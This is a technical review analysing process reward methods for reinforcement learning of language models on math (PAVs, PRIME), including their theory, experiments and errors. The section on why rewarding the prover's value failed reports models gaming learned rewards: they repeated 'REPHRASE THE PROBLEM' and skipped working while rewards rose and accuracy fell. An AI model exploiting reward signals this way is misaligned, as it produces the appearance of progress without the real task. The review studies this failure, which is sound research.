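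According to the theorem, a prover need not be better than the base policy. A weak prover may fail often, but its chance of success may still differ more between a good and a bad step than a strong base policy's does. Setlur and colleagues contrast this with distillation, in which a model copies a teacher and is usually limited by the teacher's ability.

The proof contains two sign errors, which appear in both the 2024 version and the 2025 ICLR version. Its first steps show that the gain is at least the prover's average progress under the old step probabilities minus its average progress under the new ones. The next line swaps these two averages. The update normally makes steps with high prover progress more likely, so in the correct order the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement unless the prover and the base policy disagree strongly. Later, the sign of the alignment term changes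 from plus to minus between two consecutive lines, although it is plus in the theorem.

A simple case shows that the theorem cannot hold with one constant C for all base policies. Suppose the base policy chooses equally between two steps and almost never succeeds after either. The prover always succeeds after one and never after the other, so the variance of its success probability across the steps is 0.25, and the theorem implies a gain proportional to that. But shifting probability between the steps cannot noticeably raise the base policy's accuracy, and a small update cannot teach the model to finish the solution either.

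The actual gain follows from the update rule, although Setlur and colleagues do not give this result. For small η, the new probability of step a is about

π(a|s) × [1 + η(A^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a) − αm)],

where m is the prover's average progress over the base policy's steps. If nothing changes after this step, the gain in the chance of success is the average of A^π under the new probabilities:

gain ≈ η ( Var_π[A^π] + α E_π[A^μ A^π] ).

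Every later prefix adds a term of the same form, weighted by how often the model reaches that prefix. The variance of A^π is the gain from the outcome reward alone. The variance of A^μ does not appear, so the prover affects accuracy in this update only through alignment. The prover still has to distinguish between steps, because alignment is zero if A^μ is the same for all of them.

The corrected formula also supports weak provers. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to take a careful step, after which it succeeds 95% of the time, or a careless one, after which it succeeds 90% of the time. The table gives the gain with α = 1 as a multiple of the gain from the outcome reward alone.

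| Prover | Success after careful step | Success after careless step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost hopeless | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.20 | 9 |
| Very strong | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| Weak, with the opposite preference | 0.20 | 0.60 | −7 |

The weak prover is far less likely to succeed than the base policy after either step, yet it increases the gain ninefold because carelessness lowers its chance of success more. The last prover distinguishes between the steps just as strongly but makes the model worse. Its preference is reversed, giving an alignment of −0.005, but the theorem's variance term of 0.04 would still outweigh this, so the theorem would predict an improvement.

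The correction also changes how much improvement to expect from a best-of-K prover. Setlur and colleagues calculate that when the base policy's values are small, this prover increases the variance term by a factor of about K², and they expect improvement to grow accordingly. Under the corrected formula, the gain is about 1 + αK times the gain from the outcome reward, so it grows only linearly with K.

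The formula also limits how much a prover can help a base policy that almost never succeeds. For such a policy, A^π is near zero, so the alignment is too, and the first update hardly changes accuracy. A prover could still help over many updates by leading the model to prefixes from which a correct solution is easier to find. The model would then have to learn to finish from those prefixes, but the theorem covers only a single update.

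The right prover may also change as the model improves. Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose good provers for a sequence of policies and suggest training the prover and the base policy together as a two-player game.

### Own-step credit and the shaping condition

In an appendix, Setlur and colleagues argue that their effective reward is a form of potential-based shaping. They treat Q^π as the original reward and αA^μ, which is the change in αV^μ, as the shaping reward. They conclude that the best policy under the effective reward is also best for final accuracy.

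The progress rewards have the form the shaping theorem requires, and their last difference ends in the true outcome if the prover's values are exact. But the theorem applies to the sum of the rewards over the whole solution. Crediting each step with only its own difference leaves out the later differences that would cancel the prover's values.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites the work on PAVs and proves that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas action values can lead to worse policies. The proof also adds the rewards over all steps, so it supports using prover advantages when each step is credited with its own reward plus all later ones (return-to-go). It does not cover crediting each step with its own reward alone.

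Suppose the model can write either step a or step b at some prefix, and the prover would choose each with equal probability. The prover's value before the step is 0.65, the average of its values after a and b.

| | Step a | Step b |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's chance of success afterwards | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Prover's chance of success afterwards | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Prover's progress | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Own-step credit, α = 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
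| Own-step credit, α = 5 | 1.45 | −0.75 |
| Return-to-go credit, α = 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.425 |
| Return-to-go credit, α = 5 | −2.05 | −0.25 |

The own-step credits are 0.2 + 0.25α for a and 0.5 − 0.25α for b, which are equal at α = 0.6. When α is larger, training favours a, the step from which the model itself is less likely to succeed. With return-to-go credit, b's credit is higher by 0.3(1 + α) at every α. Setlur and colleagues used weights below this example's threshold in search and well above it in reinforcement learning.

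If the model currently chooses a and b equally often, it succeeds 35% of the time. With α = 5, training moves it towards a, and its accuracy falls towards 20% unless it also gets better at continuing from a. Whether this shift is a mistake depends on whether the model can learn to do so. The prover succeeds from a 90% of the time, so some policy can reliably find a good continuation. If the model can learn this continuation, its accuracy falls only temporarily, and it may end up better than a model that learned to choose b early.

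### When the best policy survives anyway

Under idealised conditions, own-step credit still leads to correct answers for a policy that always takes the step with the highest prover value. The conditions are exact prover values, a fixed limit on the number of steps, an outcome that is either right or wrong, and steps that each lead to exactly one new prefix. Setlur and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the definition of value.

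1. The prover's value at a prefix is the average of its values after the steps it might write. At least one step must be as good as the average.
2. The value after the chosen step is therefore at least as high as the value before it. Along the whole solution, the prover's value never falls.
3. If the prover has any chance of success at the start, even 1%, the finished solution must have a value above zero.
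4. The value of a finished solution is its outcome, 0 or 1. Since it is above zero, it is 1, and the answer is correct.

This is stronger than the general guarantee for imitation learning, which Sun and colleagues describe as performing at least as well as the expert. A prover that succeeds 1% of the time is enough here because outcomes are scored only as right or wrong.

The conclusion also holds for the full credit, with any α above zero, when the policy always chooses a step with the highest Q^π + αQ^μ. The argument works backwards from the last permitted step. At that step both values equal the outcome, so the policy writes a correct answer wherever the prover has a chance of doing so. One step earlier, any step that keeps the prover's chance above zero leads to a prefix from which the policy is certain to succeed. Such a step scores more than 1, while a step that leaves the prover no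 chance scores at most 1, so the policy keeps the prover's chance above zero. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the problem itself.

In the example, a tabular model trained with α = 5 could thus move to a, lose accuracy, learn to continue from a and finally answer correctly every time. Outcome-only training could reach the same accuracy through b. Own-step credit changes which of the many optimal policies training reaches and the path it takes, but the final policy still maximizes accuracy.

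The argument depends on all of its conditions. If outcomes can earn partial credit, the prover might always score 0.6 after one step, but score 1 or 0 with equal probability after another. The greedy policy would take the first step and end with 0.6, although a perfect solution was available. If a step can lead to different prefixes, as when an agent queries a website, the prover's value can fall by chance, so the greedy policy may not reach a correct answer.

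The step limit matters because restating the problem may leave a strong prover's value unchanged, so a policy could keep restating it until it ran out of space. Exact values would fall as the limit approached, but estimates would not reflect this if the rollouts from each prefix started with a fresh token allowance. Setlur and colleagues capped solutions at 512 tokens in their reinforcement learning runs.

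The argument relies on the difference between a small chance of success and none, so learned values weaken it most directly. Setlur and colleagues trained their PAVs on estimates from 20 rollouts per prefix. If a prefix has a 5% chance of success, all 20 rollouts fail 36% of the time, and the prefix looks hopeless. A PAV can also give a hopeless prefix a high score, which would move the policy towards it. If the PAV also scores finished solutions, then with α = 5 a wrong answer outranks a correct one whenever its PAV score is more than 0.2 higher.

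Sun and colleagues calculate how much such errors can reduce a policy's performance in general tasks with a discount factor γ. If the estimated values differ from the optimal ones by ε, a policy that looks only one step ahead can fall short of the optimum by on the order of εγ/(1 − γ). Looking k steps ahead reduces the possible loss to the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, that is 99ε for one step and about 9.5ε for ten. Crediting each step with the progress of the next several steps would similarly make a language model less dependent on the prover's errors, but the credit would be noisier.

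Finally, a real model cannot learn every continuation. A small model may never learn the argument the prover uses after step a, however long it trains. Its success rate on that path would then stay near 20%, while training with a large α would keep steering it away from the step that would have given it 50%.

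## Search and training results with process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues first tested prover-based progress on a toy problem, where they could compute the prover's chances of success almost exactly. They then tested it on MATH, where they had to train a verifier to predict those chances.

### A hidden sequence of tokens

In the toy problem, a small neural network writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15. It earns an outcome reward of 1 if its output contains a hidden sequence (such as 3, 6, 0, 3, 5) and 0 otherwise. The prover is a simple program that is given the sequence. Whenever the latest tokens match the beginning of the sequence, the program makes the correct next token more likely, by an amount that depends on a strength parameter. The network was first trained to imitate this program at strength 5.

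With a prover of strength 10 and α = 1, the network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates. With the outcome reward alone, it had not reached 100% when the runs stopped at 10,000 updates, so progress rewards reduced the number of updates needed at least tenfold. After 100 updates, pass@N (the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds) also grew five times faster with N for the network trained with progress rewards.

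Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. With weaker or stronger provers, progress was close to zero at most prefixes. All the useful provers were stronger than the network was at the start, so the toy problem doesn't support the claim that a prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train.

The saving is also measured in updates rather than samples. In the 2024 version of the paper, Setlur and colleagues estimated the values with more than 100 rollouts per prefix but trained on only 64 outputs per update. The prover also had access to the hidden sequence, an advantage that a prover for math problems lacks, so its progress rewards revealed the answer one token at a time.

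### Training the verifier

Setlur and colleagues used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on MATH, as base policies. Every verifier was a fine-tuned Gemma 9B. For each policy, they collected more than 300,000 prefixes and estimated the value of each prefix from 20 rollouts, or about 6 million completions per policy.

A fixed sampling budget allows either more solutions or more rollouts from each prefix. More solutions gave better verifiers when the budget was small, but more rollouts gave better verifiers when it was larger, because they made the labels less noisy.

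Random sampling of solutions has a drawback for this purpose, because most steps hardly change the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore used a "first pit" strategy:

1. Find a prefix from which the policy succeeds often.
2. Take an incorrect solution that continues from it.
3. Locate the first step after which the estimated value is zero. This is the first pit.
4. Estimate the values of all prefixes up to that step with many rollouts, and train the verifier on them.

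In each such solution, the value falls from high to zero, so the training data includes many examples of large negative progress. Verifiers trained on this data guided search better than those trained on random solutions, especially when there were few solutions to start from.

### Beam search on MATH

The search keeps N prefixes. The base policy generates three candidate next steps for each, and the search keeps the N extensions with the highest Q^π + αA^μ. An outcome reward model then selects among the finished solutions. Setlur and colleagues compared this search with best-of-N, in which the outcome model selects among complete solutions.

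| Base policy | Accuracy gain (points) | Compute saving, results figure | Compute saving, main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 5× | 10× |
| Gemma 9B | 10 | 2× | 10× |
| Gemma 27B | 8 | 1.5× | 5× |

The abstract's range of 1.5 to 5 times matches the figure, but a heading in the main text gives 5 to 10 times. Both ranges compare beam search with best-of-N. According to the main text, the target is the accuracy of best-of-128, and the comparison counts the three steps sampled from each prefix. Counting those steps cannot explain the discrepancy, because it would change all three savings by the same factor, and the two sets of savings differ by factors of 2, 5 and 3.3. The lower figures, which the conclusion repeats, are safer to cite.

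The evidence for the gains in accuracy is stronger. Setlur and colleagues ran each search five times on 500 test problems. With that many problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 8 to 10 points.

Part of the gain comes from choosing better among finished solutions. With Gemma 9B and N = 128, using the verifier only for this choice already beat the outcome model by 4 points. The rest depends on which prefixes the search keeps. Beam search needed one-eighth as much compute when it ranked prefixes by the combined score instead of Q^π alone. In a preliminary comparison, search with the combined score also needed one-eighth as much compute as AlphaLLM, a search method that gives a bonus to uncertain prefixes.

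These searches did not need a second model, because the prover was a best-of-4 policy whose values Setlur and colleagues calculated from the base policy's estimated values. If a step changes the base policy's chance of success from v to q, its score is therefore

q + α[(1 − v)⁴ − (1 − q)⁴].

A best-of-K prover ranks steps that share a prefix in the same order as the base policy, so this score can only change the order of steps from different prefixes. In the earlier beam-search example, step A1 lowers the estimated success probability from 0.60 to 0.55, and step B1 raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. At α = 0.5, A1 scores 0.542 and B1 scores 0.589, so the search keeps B1.

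With weights between 0.2 and 0.6, the combined score helped even when the base policy was its own prover. Much of the improvement over Q^π thus seems to come from spreading the search over more prefixes. Pass@N supports this explanation, because search with the combined score found at least one correct solution more often than search with Q^π or independent sampling.

The combined score also predicted the final outcome better than Q^π did at every step. If the learned values were exact, past progress would add no information, so they must contain errors that the progress term partly offsets.

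Setlur and colleagues then varied the prover. For Gemma 2B, they tried best-of-K provers from K = 2 to K = 32, and K = 4 was best at every beam size. They also tried each model as a prover for the others, with a beam of 16. The 9B prover worked best for the 2B base policy, and the 27B prover worked best for the 9B base policy. But for the 27B base policy, the 9B prover beat the 27B prover.

They take this last result as evidence that a weaker prover can distinguish better between a strong model's steps, but there are two other possible explanations. A 9B verifier may predict a 9B model's success more accurately than a 27B model's. They also tuned α once for each base policy and kept it for every prover, although progress under one prover may be several times larger than under another. The comparison may partly measure which prover happened to suit the chosen α.

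### Reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B and 9B models on their own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. They then trained the models with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using a learned baseline. The batch size was 32, and each solution could have at most 512 tokens.

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
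| Updates | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight α | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy with progress rewards, three seeds (%) | 25.85, 25.77, 25.73 | 55.72, 55.89, 55.61 |
| Gain over the rejection-fine-tuned model (points) | 11 | 15 |
| Gain over outcome-only training (points) | 7 | 6 |
| Reduction in updates needed to match outcome-only training | 6× | 5× |

The reported gain over outcome-only training for the 9B model is more than 7 points in the main text but 6 in the training curve and the conclusion. According to Setlur and colleagues, earlier attempts to use automatically labelled PRMs in reinforcement learning had gained only 1 to 2%. Training with progress rewards gave repeatable results across three seeds, but the paper lists no matching set of seeds for the outcome-only runs.

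The reward used to train the outcome-only model is not entirely clear. Setlur and colleagues define the objective as the expected value of the exact outcome reward R, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with the correct one. But they call the method ORM-RL, after outcome reward models, and their estimate of the resources required includes a learned outcome model that scores each complete solution. Exact checking is more likely because the definition is explicit. If a learned model did supply the reward, its errors could explain part of the gap.

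The progress rewards also received more tuning than outcome-only training, which has no weight α to tune. Setlur and colleagues started at α = 10 and halved it until training clearly beat the outcome reward, which happened at 5. They then searched from 0.5 to 6.0 in steps of 0.5 on validation problems. Most weights in that range helped, so the gain does not depend on one particular value, but the failure at 10 shows that a prover can have too much influence.

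At the chosen weights, the learned verifier counts for more than the verified outcome. *VeriGate* (2026), which uses the outcome check to control how step scores enter GRPO, warns that learned process rewards can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking. The runs with progress rewards did not collapse, but they provide little evidence about longer training because the verifier stayed fixed for at most 10,000 updates at a low learning rate.

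### How much the separate prover contributed

Setlur and colleagues tried the 2B and 9B models from before rejection fine-tuning as provers for each policy. The 2B prover worked better for both policies. It was far less accurate than the 9B policy from the start, so the 9B result is direct evidence that a weaker prover can help.

The 2B result is harder to attribute to a separate prover, because the prover was an earlier version of the policy being trained. If the two were identical, the progress term with α = 5 would only multiply the expected gradient by six. The two did differ, and Setlur and colleagues report that the policy overtook both provers within a few updates. But at the start of training, the prover and the policy probably still ranked most steps similarly.

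Even so, progress rewards could have sped up training by reducing noise. The outcome minus an accurate baseline equals a step's advantage plus noise from the rest of the solution. Adding five times the exact advantage makes the advantage term six times as large and leaves the noise unchanged. Improving the signal-to-noise ratio that much by averaging would take 36 times as many solutions. The real benefit is smaller because a learned verifier makes errors, but a sixfold saving does not require a prover with different preferences.

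The larger credit may also have helped by making the KL penalty relatively weaker, since both methods used a KL coefficient of 0.001. Two further runs could separate these explanations, one with six times the outcome reward and one with progress measured under the current policy at α = 5. Setlur and colleagues argue that measuring progress under the current policy, as VinePPO does, should gain much less than using a good separate prover, but they base this on their theorem and the toy problem, not on a comparison between trained language models.

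They tested whether a discount could make a strong prover more useful. A prover that can solve a problem from anywhere may still need fewer steps after a good prefix, so they reduced its reward for each additional step. When they trained the 2B model this way with the 9B prover, it did worse than with the undiscounted 2B prover. Their explanation is that a strong prover tends to ignore the existing text and start its own solution, which takes about the same number of steps from any prefix.

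Progress rewards also left the model with more varied solutions. For every N up to 128, the 2B model's pass@N was more than 7 points higher after training with progress rewards than after outcome-only training. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, so it had lost the ability to find some correct solutions.

Setlur and colleagues also looked at problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model trained with progress rewards solved substantially more of these than the outcome-trained model, and it needed only 16 or 32 attempts to solve many of them. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the credit that promising steps receive in failed solutions.

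### Why rewarding the prover's value failed

In several runs with Q^μ in place of A^μ, the model showed the same failure, opening every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The sample solutions then name a suitable formula and give an answer with little or no working. For one triangle, the model started to apply Pythagoras' theorem, stopped, and gave the area as 48 instead of 52.

A similar run added step rewards to the outcome reward, using the base policy's own values as predicted by a PRM. The rewards kept rising during training while accuracy on the test problems fell quickly. The same kind of PRM had worked for choosing among solutions and for beam search, but that success did not carry over to training.

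Q^μ and A^μ give the same expected gradient under own-step credit, but Q^μ makes the gradient noisier when training uses only a sample of the possible steps.

Suppose the prover solves a problem 95% of the time, whether it starts from the problem alone or after a step that restates it. After a slightly harmful step, it succeeds 85% of the time. With α = 5, the prover's part of the credit is as follows.

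| Step | Credit from Q^μ | Credit from A^μ |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 4.75 | 0 |
| Slightly harmful step | 4.25 | −0.50 |

The difference is 0.50 in both columns, but Q^μ also gives the harmful step a large positive credit. If the model writes each step half the time, the mean squared credit is about 160 times as large with Q^μ as with A^μ. Averaging out this noise would take far more than 32 solutions per update.

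One likely reason the same phrase kept appearing is that the model can use it for any problem, so reinforcement accumulates on the same few words. Useful first steps vary from one problem to the next, which spreads their reinforcement over many different texts. Noise alone does not fully explain the repetition, because it would make different runs settle on different steps.

An accurate baseline would have prevented the failure by subtracting the part of Q^μ that is common to all steps. The trainer included a learned baseline, but it apparently did not remove enough of this part in time. With A^μ, this part is subtracted before training begins, so the subtraction does not depend on how quickly a baseline learns.

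### The cost of the verifier and the limits of the evidence

The savings in reinforcement learning don't include much of the computation used to build the verifier. If a batch of 32 means 32 solutions, the whole 2B run used 320,000 solutions. Matching the accuracy of outcome-only training in a sixth of the updates saved about 267,000 of them. Labelling the verifier's training data took about 6 million completions. These were shorter than full solutions because they started from prefixes, but together they still contained far more text than the solutions saved in training.

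Setlur and colleagues estimate that the 2B model needed 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations with progress rewards to reach the accuracy that took 5.9 × 10¹⁸ with the outcome reward. This estimate covers only reinforcement learning, not training the verifier, which was fine-tuned for 20,000 updates on 32 examples each. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that fine-tuning takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations if the examples average 200 tokens. This is about twice the saving, even without counting any rollouts.

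Setlur and colleagues point out that the compute used to train the verifier is spread over all its later uses. This is a good argument for search, where one verifier can serve any number of new problems, but a weaker one for reinforcement learning, where a new base policy may need a new prover and verifier. The better reason to train the verifier is the higher final accuracy, which the outcome-only runs did not reach within the same number of updates.

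All these results come from one group, one model family and one dataset. The later rollout-based version in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* avoids the errors of a trained verifier, as Setlur and colleagues had suggested.

The models were also weak by later standards. After training with progress rewards, Gemma 2B solved about 26% of the MATH test problems. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, reached 76% on MATH with the outcome reward alone. A model that fails on three problems out of four gets few positive outcomes, so it has more to gain from step rewards than a model that usually succeeds.

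Labelling longer solutions would require much more computation. Zhang cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 problems, 45 times the limit in these experiments. If steps stay the same length, a solution 45 times as long has 45 times as many prefixes, and the rollouts from them are on average 45 times as long. Labelling every prefix with 20 rollouts would then require generating about 2,000 times as much text per solution.

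## Value differences from log-probability ratios: PRIME

Implicit process rewards avoid the cost of labelling prefixes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a reward model only on whether finished solutions are correct, then obtain a reward for every step from the same model. The score of a solution y is a log-ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to its text:

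r_φ(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π_φ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β is a scale factor, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.05. Training raises the scores of correct solutions and lowers those of wrong ones, so π_φ shifts probability towards text typical of correct solutions.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The score is therefore a sum with one term per token, and that term is the token's reward:

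rₜ = β log [π_φ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

A token that is twice as probable under π_φ as under π_ref receives a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The reward for a longer step is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

### Why the running sum is a value

Let q(s) be the sum of the token rewards up to prefix s. Four steps show that q(s) is a kind of value.

1. By definition, exp(r_φ(y)/β) = π_φ(y)/π_ref(y).
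2. A solution that begins with s consists of s and a continuation z. Its ratio is the ratio for the prefix, exp(q(s)/β), times the ratio for the continuation, π_φ(z|s)/π_ref(z|s).
3. If the reference model writes the continuations, the average ratio for the continuation is Σ_z π_ref(z|s) × π_φ(z|s)/π_ref(z|s) = Σ_z π_φ(z|s) = 1.
4. The average of exp(r_φ(y)/β) over these continuations is therefore exp(q(s)/β).

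Taking logarithms gives

q(s) = β log E_{z∼π_ref}[exp(r_φ(y)/β) | s].

The quantity q(s) is called a soft value, an average of the final scores that gives exponentially more weight to higher scores. Each token's reward is the change in soft value, q(sₜ₊₁) − q(sₜ). The reference model serves as the prover, because q(s) depends on how solutions would score if that model completed them from s.

The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the prefix scores agree with the model's own scores for finished solutions, but either can disagree with the true outcomes. Yuan and colleagues describe q as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but in their proposition that reward is the learned score r_φ.

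### Soft values and success probabilities

Suppose the learned scores were 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, up to a per-problem constant that cancels in the differences. If the reference model succeeds from a prefix with probability V, the soft value is β log(1 − V + V·exp(1/β)).

| | Success probability | Soft value, β = 1 | Soft value, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless prefix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
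| Very unlikely to succeed | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Before the decisive expansion in the opening example | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| After it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for the expansion | +0.60 | +0.48 | +0.05 |
| Reward for an error that removes all chance of success | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.95 |

Yuan and colleagues prove that the soft value lies between the average score and the highest possible score. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. They argue that a value in between may be more accurate, because the average is too low when a weak model misses correct solutions and the maximum is too high. However, the average underestimates only what a better model could do, not the reference model's own chances.

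At β = 0.05, the soft value is close to the maximum. The soft value is about 1 + β log V unless V is almost zero, so the reward for a step is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the step multiplies the chance of success. Raising that chance from 1% to 2% gives a reward of 0.035, the same as raising it from 40% to 80%. The penalty for a fatal error is far larger than the reward for a good step. In practice, a reward model only approximates these numbers.

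Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, independently developed a similar soft value, with the initial policy as the reference. Using their PRM to select among finished solutions gave accuracy 1% higher on GSM8K and 2 to 3% higher on MATH than using earlier PRMs.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their reward models by using them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 candidate solutions from each of three language models. The average accuracy on MATH-500 was 50.4% with their best training objective, which compares pairs of correct and wrong solutions, and 48.4% with cross-entropy, which needs no pairs. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels for the same problems reached 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding those step labels to the implicit model's training did not help.

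These results support using the scores to choose solutions, but they are weak evidence that q is an accurate value. Accuracy hardly changed when Yuan and colleagues left out the reference model and scored solutions by π_φ alone. Without π_ref, the identity describes continuations by a model that picks tokens uniformly at random, which would almost never solve a problem.

### How PRIME uses the token rewards

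*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, a method that brought these rewards into reinforcement learning. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one language model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each round then proceeds as follows.

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
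2. The trainer discards problems on which the policy succeeds too often or too rarely.
3. The reward model scores every token of the remaining solutions.
4. The trainer updates the reward model on the same solutions, using only their outcomes.
5. The trainer computes the credit for every token and updates the policy with PPO's limit on policy changes.

The credit for token t in a solution of T tokens is

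Aₜ = Σⱼ₌ₜᵀ γʲ⁻ᵗ (rⱼ − b) + R − R̄.

R̄ is the average outcome of the other solutions to the problem, and b is a baseline computed from their average process rewards. This is return-to-go credit. With γ = 1, the token rewards from t onwards add up to r_φ(y) − q(sₜ), so the credit is

R + r_φ(y) − q(sₜ) − R̄ − (T − t + 1)b.

Here q(sₜ) is only a baseline, so apart from the effect of b, the token rewards change the expected gradient exactly as a single reward of r_φ(y) at the end of the solution would. The intermediate values in PRIME affect only the noise in the gradient estimate, unlike the prover's values in process advantage verifiers.

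This may explain why Cui and colleagues got similar training rewards whether they used the frozen initial model or the latest version of the policy as the reference.

### The learned score at the end

PRIME's token rewards have the form of potential-based shaping with q as the potential, but they don't meet the condition that guarantees an unchanged optimal policy. That condition requires the potential to be the same for every finished solution, and in PRIME it is r_φ(y), a learned score that differs between solutions. Cui and colleagues' argument that PRIME leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it is potential-based shaping therefore fails.

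Unlike a score between 0 and 1, a log-ratio has no fixed range, so a wrong solution can score well above a correct one. At β = 0.05, two solutions whose scores differ by 1 have probability ratios that differ by a factor of about 500 million. Over 1,000 tokens, an average difference of 2% per token is enough to produce that gap.

The baseline b causes another departure, because the trainer subtracts it from each token's reward before adding them up. This creates a length bias, in which a negative b favours long solutions and a positive b favours short ones.

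Updating the reward model reduces the danger from wrong solutions that score highly, because the answer check marks them as wrong and the next update lowers their scores. Cui and colleagues note that r_φ can match R only up to a constant, because the probabilities under π_φ must sum to 1. If r_φ matched R up to a constant for every solution, the total reward would be 2R plus a constant for each problem, and the best policies would be the same as under R.

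### Potentials that change during training

The updates also mean that the potential keeps changing. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this alone does no harm. They give the potential a second argument, the time at which the learner arrives in a state:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The learner adds a state's potential on arrival and subtracts the same number on leaving, so the terms cancel as before and leave only the potential of the first state. The proof does not require the potential to stop changing, although earlier researchers had suggested that a learner could not settle on a policy until it did. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this with random potentials that never stabilise. They also showed that changing potentials break Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and a different starting table, since a starting table cannot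 reflect later changes.

The theorem would not apply if the first half of a solution were scored with one version of the reward model and the second half with the next. The prefix where the halves meet would then have two potentials, and their difference would remain in the total. PRIME avoids this by scoring each whole solution with one version. Cui and colleagues tried scoring before and after the reward model's update, and the policy's training rewards were similar.

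Devlin and Kudenko's proof assumes an endless sequence of states, so there is no final potential. A written solution ends, so their theorem covers PRIME's changing reward model but not the nonzero score that model gives the finished text.

### Gains over the outcome reward

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked solutions, then trained it on mathematics and programming problems. The outcome reward was 1 or 0 for mathematics and the share of tests passed for code. They compared PRIME with RLOO using the outcome reward alone. They used no KL penalty, so a weaker penalty relative to the reward cannot explain the gains.

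| Test set | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Outcome reward, 240 steps (%) | PRIME, 240 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 |

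The average improvement of 15.1 points in the abstract compares PRIME after 592 steps with the model before reinforcement learning. With equal training length, PRIME gains 12.2 points and the outcome reward alone gains 8.1, a difference of 4.1 points.

A single checkpoint is an uncertain measure, since PRIME's average was 36.8% at step 80, 36.5% at step 160 and 41.0% at step 240. But longer runs support a gain of about this size, as PRIME led by 3.7 points in runs of 800 steps and by about 4.4 points with 16 solutions per problem instead of four.

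PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, which is 28% longer (the text gives 24%), so reaching that reward took about half the time. PRIME added 1.8 points to REINFORCE, 1.7 to GRPO and 3.6 to PPO. The REINFORCE version does not subtract b, so the effect on length cannot be the only source of improvement.

In a comparison with VinePPO on RhoMath 1.1B, PRIME reached 18.8% on MATH-500 in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO reached 18.4% in 13.9 hours. The difference in accuracy is only two problems out of 500. PRIME was much faster because it needs no rollouts from prefixes.

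### Which part of PRIME helps

Cui and colleagues tested four ways of computing credit, with γ = 1. The last column leaves out the small AIME 2024 set.

| Credit for token t | Average over seven test sets (%) | Average without AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| R minus the prediction of a value network | 35.8 | 40.2 |
| R − q(sₜ) | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| R + r_φ(y) − q(sₜ) | 37.8 | 42.9 |

They conclude that an implicit PRM works better as a source of rewards than as a value model. But the last two rows differ only by r_φ(y), which is the same for every token in a solution. The improvement between them therefore comes from adding a learned score for the whole solution, not from finer credit for individual tokens. None of the four runs used R + r_φ(y) as the reward, a test that would show whether the token-level part contributes anything.

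R − q(sₜ) may have given a weak result because the sum q is zero at the start of every problem, so as a baseline it can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

It is less clear why a learned score helps when the trainer already knows the outcome. Gao and colleagues found no benefit from adding a conventional outcome reward model. r_φ may help because it carries information from earlier batches and so separates typical correct solutions from lucky ones. Updating r_φ during training also seems to matter.

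To test these updates, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit PRM on 500,000 additional solutions, mostly to see whether starting with a better reward model would help. When they froze this PRM, its accuracy at separating correct from wrong solutions started high but fell as the policy changed. Updating it throughout training raised its accuracy and produced a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that started as a copy of the fine-tuned model and learned only from the policy's own solutions. Reward model size made little difference. With a 7B policy, reward models of 3B, 7B and 14B led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% on six mathematics test sets.

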